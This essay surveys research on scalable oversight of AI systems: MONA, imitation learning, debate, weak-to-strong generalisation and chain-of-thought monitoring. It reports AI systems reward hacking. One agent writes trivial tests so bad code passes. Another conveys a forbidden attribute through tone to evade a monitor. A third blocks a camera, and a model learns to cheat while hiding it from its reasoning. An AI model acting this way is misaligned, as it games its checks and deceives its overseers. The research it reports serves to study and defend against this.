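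Other odd errors come from the form in which a system receives its task. Early chatbots miscounted the letters in common words, partly because a language model receives text in chunks of several letters rather than as individual letters. A person who had only heard a word spoken might make the same mistake. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed in 2019 that people could often guess which wrong label a network would give to a picture designed to fool it. If people can anticipate an error, the process behind it is probably less alien than it looks. People also make errors that another sort of mind would find bizarre. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has arrowheads pointing inward, even after the viewer has measured them.

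KataGo's mistake is better evidence of a difference because further training didn't fix it after people discovered it. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to variations that look almost the same to people. It seems to have learned how to handle particular shapes but not the general idea. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a person can learn from a single loss and KataGo's network can't change during a match. But that would not explain why so much training between matches failed to solve the problem.

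Collections of AI failures also exaggerate how strange the systems are. Tseng and colleagues looked for blunders that a person would not make, and mistakes that people share get much less attention. A fair comparison would require a representative sample of errors, which is hard to get from a system that makes few. If a system and an expert each got one question in a thousand wrong, a test of 10,000 questions would yield only about ten errors from each, too few to show much about whether the two tend to miss the same questions.

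Even a real difference of this kind does not show whether a system has ideas beyond human reach. The ring attack shows that KataGo lacks a concept that amateurs have, but the evidence on whether it also has concepts that professionals lack comes from its good moves.

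## Can people oversee work they could not have done?

*Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of work that people could not reliably supervise. By the end of 2026 people could confirm such a proof with Lean, although they could not yet fully explain it. Few tasks can be checked this well. For the rest, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight is meant to widen the spotlight, usually by having AI systems help a person judge. The alternative is to train a system to stay inside it.

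### Approving steps or rewarding outcomes

Developers can score a piece of work by its result, which researchers call outcome supervision, or score each step, which they call process supervision. A pupil who makes two mistakes in a sum that cancel out gets full marks under outcome supervision but not under process supervision. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school arithmetic. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models needed feedback on their steps, or a good imitation of it, to reach right answers by correct reasoning.

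Outcome supervision doesn't require anyone to understand the steps, so AlphaGo Zero could learn moves nobody had taught it. The weakness of outcome supervision is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A Go program is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want, but most rewards are imperfect measures of success.

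Scoring the steps doesn't solve this problem by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps, so a system learns to take a poorly rated step if it leads to higher rewards later. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") removes this incentive by reinforcing each step only for its own reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

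Suppose an agent can write a thorough test for its own work, which the overseer scores at 0.9, or a sloppy one, which the overseer scores at 0.7. The thorough test leads to a later reward of 0.5, and the sloppy one to a later reward of 1.0 because bad work passes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later reward to the overseer's score, so the agent learns to write the sloppy test, which totals 1.7 against 1.4. MONA leaves out the later reward, so the agent learns to write the thorough test. The overseer only has to prefer the thorough test in advance, without having to foresee how the agent would exploit the sloppy one.

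Farquhar and colleagues tried this with a language model that first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same feedback, it received a lower measured reward but did better on the researchers' hidden tests.

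In another experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the researchers' artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning rarely triggered the monitor, but its decisions were too accurate to have come from the permitted facts. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh teacher's, though they were identical. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on a form did not affect its performance.

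The third environment was a simple grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes, which earned the reward twice, while MONA taught it to push in just one.

These environments are very simple, and the researchers built a multi-step hack into each one. MONA does not address single-step hacks, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected test answers. The overseer's approval also must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers replaced the forecast in the loan experiment with the results of decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

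MONA also sacrifices some ability. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with it. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have given it a low score in advance. But a system trained with MONA can still exceed human level, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The researchers prove that the agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the average result the expert would get by taking over from there. This guarantee holds only in an ideal case, because real forecasts of that result contain errors. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

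In practice, overseers would often be AI models trained on limited examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such overseers on the grid. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best of Heath's trained overseers, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents had probably learned too little for either of Heath's results to mean much.

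### Would a system that only imitates people be safe?

A stricter way to keep a system near human behaviour is to train it only by imitation. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained this way would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would let everyone die. A system that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

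Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss assume that some part of the imitator would pursue a goal of its own. Yudkowsky, for example, pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a manager's next email, an imitator might work out what she would do, but it has no reason to act on any other plan. It also only needs to simulate ordinary human planning, which doesn't involve taking over the world to make sure a project succeeds.

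Another objection is that a hidden planner might imitate people well during training so that it survives to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training, this planner could usefully do only one thing, which is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates people. A component that approved everything would do the same job, so training would tend to gradually remove the planner. They admit that this reply is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

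The main argument is persuasive for a faithful copy of one person working at human speed. It is weaker when developers make an imitator superhuman by running a million fast copies of it. No person has ever been in that position, so human records show little about what a good imitation would do. Researchers have also debated online whether very capable imitators might start pursuing goals in order to predict people better. Today's language models mostly don't seem to do this, since the easiest way to get one to pursue a goal is to have it imitate a person who is pursuing it.

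Further training by reward removes the assurance. In one online exchange, a critic imagined a program that learned to play Pac-Man by imitating people who were all nice to the ghosts. If its developers then trained it to increase its score, it would quickly stop being nice, because kindness earns no points. A defender of imitation replied that better methods might imitate people faithfully over long periods, including how they learn, and so need no reward, but nobody has shown how to do this.

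Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible, and they think regulators will need to restrict the planners. Today's leading language models are not pure imitators, because they are later trained by reward, but they are not clear cases of such planners either. The argument therefore applies to base models and not to most of the systems people use.

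### Debate

Debate is a method for helping people judge answers they could not have found themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, each aiming to win. As in amplification, a hard question is broken into easier ones, but the debaters choose which of them to pursue.

Suppose a system gives the number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them, so the system also has to give the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The system then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

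Irving and colleagues describe Go in similar terms. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but another copy of AlphaZero can reply to it, and the two can play on until the final score shows which was right. That single game is evidence about a tree of possible games too large for anyone to examine. In theory, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of what the debaters write.

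The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested for each type of question. The claim holds in the prime-number example because a capable opponent can always find the false half. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it fails. A dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a thousand steps, one of which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest opponent may know the conclusion is false, but has only one chance in a thousand of naming the bad step. Such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

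They solve this by having the opponent, called the estimator, give each step a probability instead of naming the flaw. The other debater, the prover, must show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, the prover can't reliably do this, and the false conclusion loses.

This protection can also cause the protocol to reject correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance, the conclusion has only a 37 per cent chance, even if every step is right. Acceptance is therefore guaranteed only for arguments that small changes in the probabilities would not overturn. Long mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so formal checking suits them better.

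### Do debates help real judges?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might have been arguing for the wrong answer, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

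Debate corrected some false beliefs, but more than two in five judges still chose wrongly between two options. Groups did better, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

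The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the pairings where debate failed, judges tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion. A good criticism gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism may be enough. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

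Debate may matter more during training, when a system has many chances to learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the scores it gave kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them.

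| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Outside mathematics, developers often have no correct answers to use for deciding when to stop training, so a method that doesn't get worse is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

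This success depended on limiting the length of the criticisms. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words prevented this, but it can stop the critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Whether lies are harder to defend therefore depends partly on how people design the debate.

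Some judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's score by 6.3 points but lowered two stronger judges' scores by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The comparison used only one pair of advisers.

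### How much weaker can the overseer be?

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a strong model learns from a weak model's answers, including its mistakes. They hoped the strong model would learn the task without copying the errors, and called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 90 if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 after learning from the weak model's answers, it has recovered half of the gap. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The results were worse for chess puzzles and for predicting which answers people prefer.

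The experiment showed that a student can surpass its teacher, but researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers. Human errors may also be easier for a strong model to copy than the errors of a small model. Kim and colleagues consider this approach and two others insufficient by themselves. Later work often keeps the weak supervisor but gives it help, as Kenton and colleagues did with a critic.

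In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to win despite the oversight, and gave every model an Elo rating for each role. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on users' votes.

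For a system 400 points stronger than its overseer, the fitted lines give a success rate of 51.7 per cent in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in the other three games. A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, whereas an overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games. At that gap, the judge would therefore learn almost nothing from the debates. The estimates fall further for stronger systems, and the one for debate levels off near 50 per cent.

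More encouragingly, they found that on questions that test for common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at winning, while more capable judges chose the right side more often. If that continued, developers could improve debate by improving the judge, and more capable debaters would not cancel out the gain.

Developers might also bridge a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so this helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. A single stage would succeed 9 per cent of the time. With four equal stages, each would succeed 76 per cent of the time, and all four 33 per cent of the time. If the game favoured neither side and the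 gap were 400 points, one stage would succeed 9 per cent of the time, but two equal stages would both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

All these figures come from models told to play a role, and from straight lines fitted to the results. Factors other than the gap in general ability also matter. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself and the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent, but criticism still improved the judge's verdicts by 14 points. The puzzles included worked examples that the judge could use to test a criticism. A large gap is probably much harder to bridge when the judge has nothing like these to check against.

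### Keeping the work readable

Developers can also train a system to produce work that a weaker judge can follow. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school arithmetic. They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They also trained one version of a larger model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. They repeated this for several rounds, so the small model learned from increasingly convincing mistakes.

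As training went on, people with little time to check the work got better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. Elasky and colleagues note that this training aims at readable reasoning, not true conclusions. A model trained only to be right also became more accurate than one that had to be easy to check as well.

A finished solution may not show how the system reached it, so some researchers want to preserve the chain of thought as a separate source of evidence. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that monitoring it is an imperfect but valuable safeguard. They expected it to be informative because a model has to write down intermediate results on hard tasks, and often writes down its intentions even when it doesn't have to. They asked developers to measure how much a monitor can learn from the chain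 of thought and to consider this when choosing training methods.

The main danger they saw was that training could make the text less informative. In another OpenAI study from 2025, for example, researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

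The loan experiment is less clear evidence for this danger than it first seems. The monitor's reward was once reversed by accident, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone, probably because earlier training had already made it less likely to mention the subject. A model can therefore hide information from a monitor even when the monitor does not penalise mentioning it.

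More recent evidence is mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer chains were more informative, and training by reward had not noticeably reduced what monitors could learn from them. But GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought suggests that models can now do more without written reasoning. It is no longer safe to assume that a model had to write out its reasoning to do a task that takes a person only minutes, though the assumption is still reasonable for work that would take a person days.

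### Understanding the work or checking the result

These methods make very different demands on people. Some require them to understand the work itself, and others only require one reliable judgement.

| Method | What people have to do | Do they need to understand the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving steps in advance, as in MONA | Judge whether each step is likely to help | Yes, well enough to see why each step is useful |
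| Readable solutions | Follow the solution and notice mistakes | Yes |
| Monitoring chains of thought | Recognise signs of a bad method or intention | Partly |
| Debate | Judge the point that the debaters end on | No, if that point is simple enough |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Give answers that are right often enough | No |
| Rewarding outcomes | Define success exactly and measure it | No |

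An AI model can take over some of these jobs, as in most of the experiments above, but people then need a reason to trust that model. Imitation learning doesn't fit easily into the table, because people supply examples of good work instead of judging new work. It offers no way to check an answer that goes beyond those examples.

A reliable check lets people benefit from a process they can't imitate without having to understand it. Go programs and formal proofs are the clearest cases. Without such a check, people have to rely on understanding, so they give up any good strategy that nobody could have recognised as good beforehand. This matters less when they can safely test the strategy. Biologists can safely test a predicted protein shape, but not a plan to release a modified organism, because the only complete test would be the release itself.
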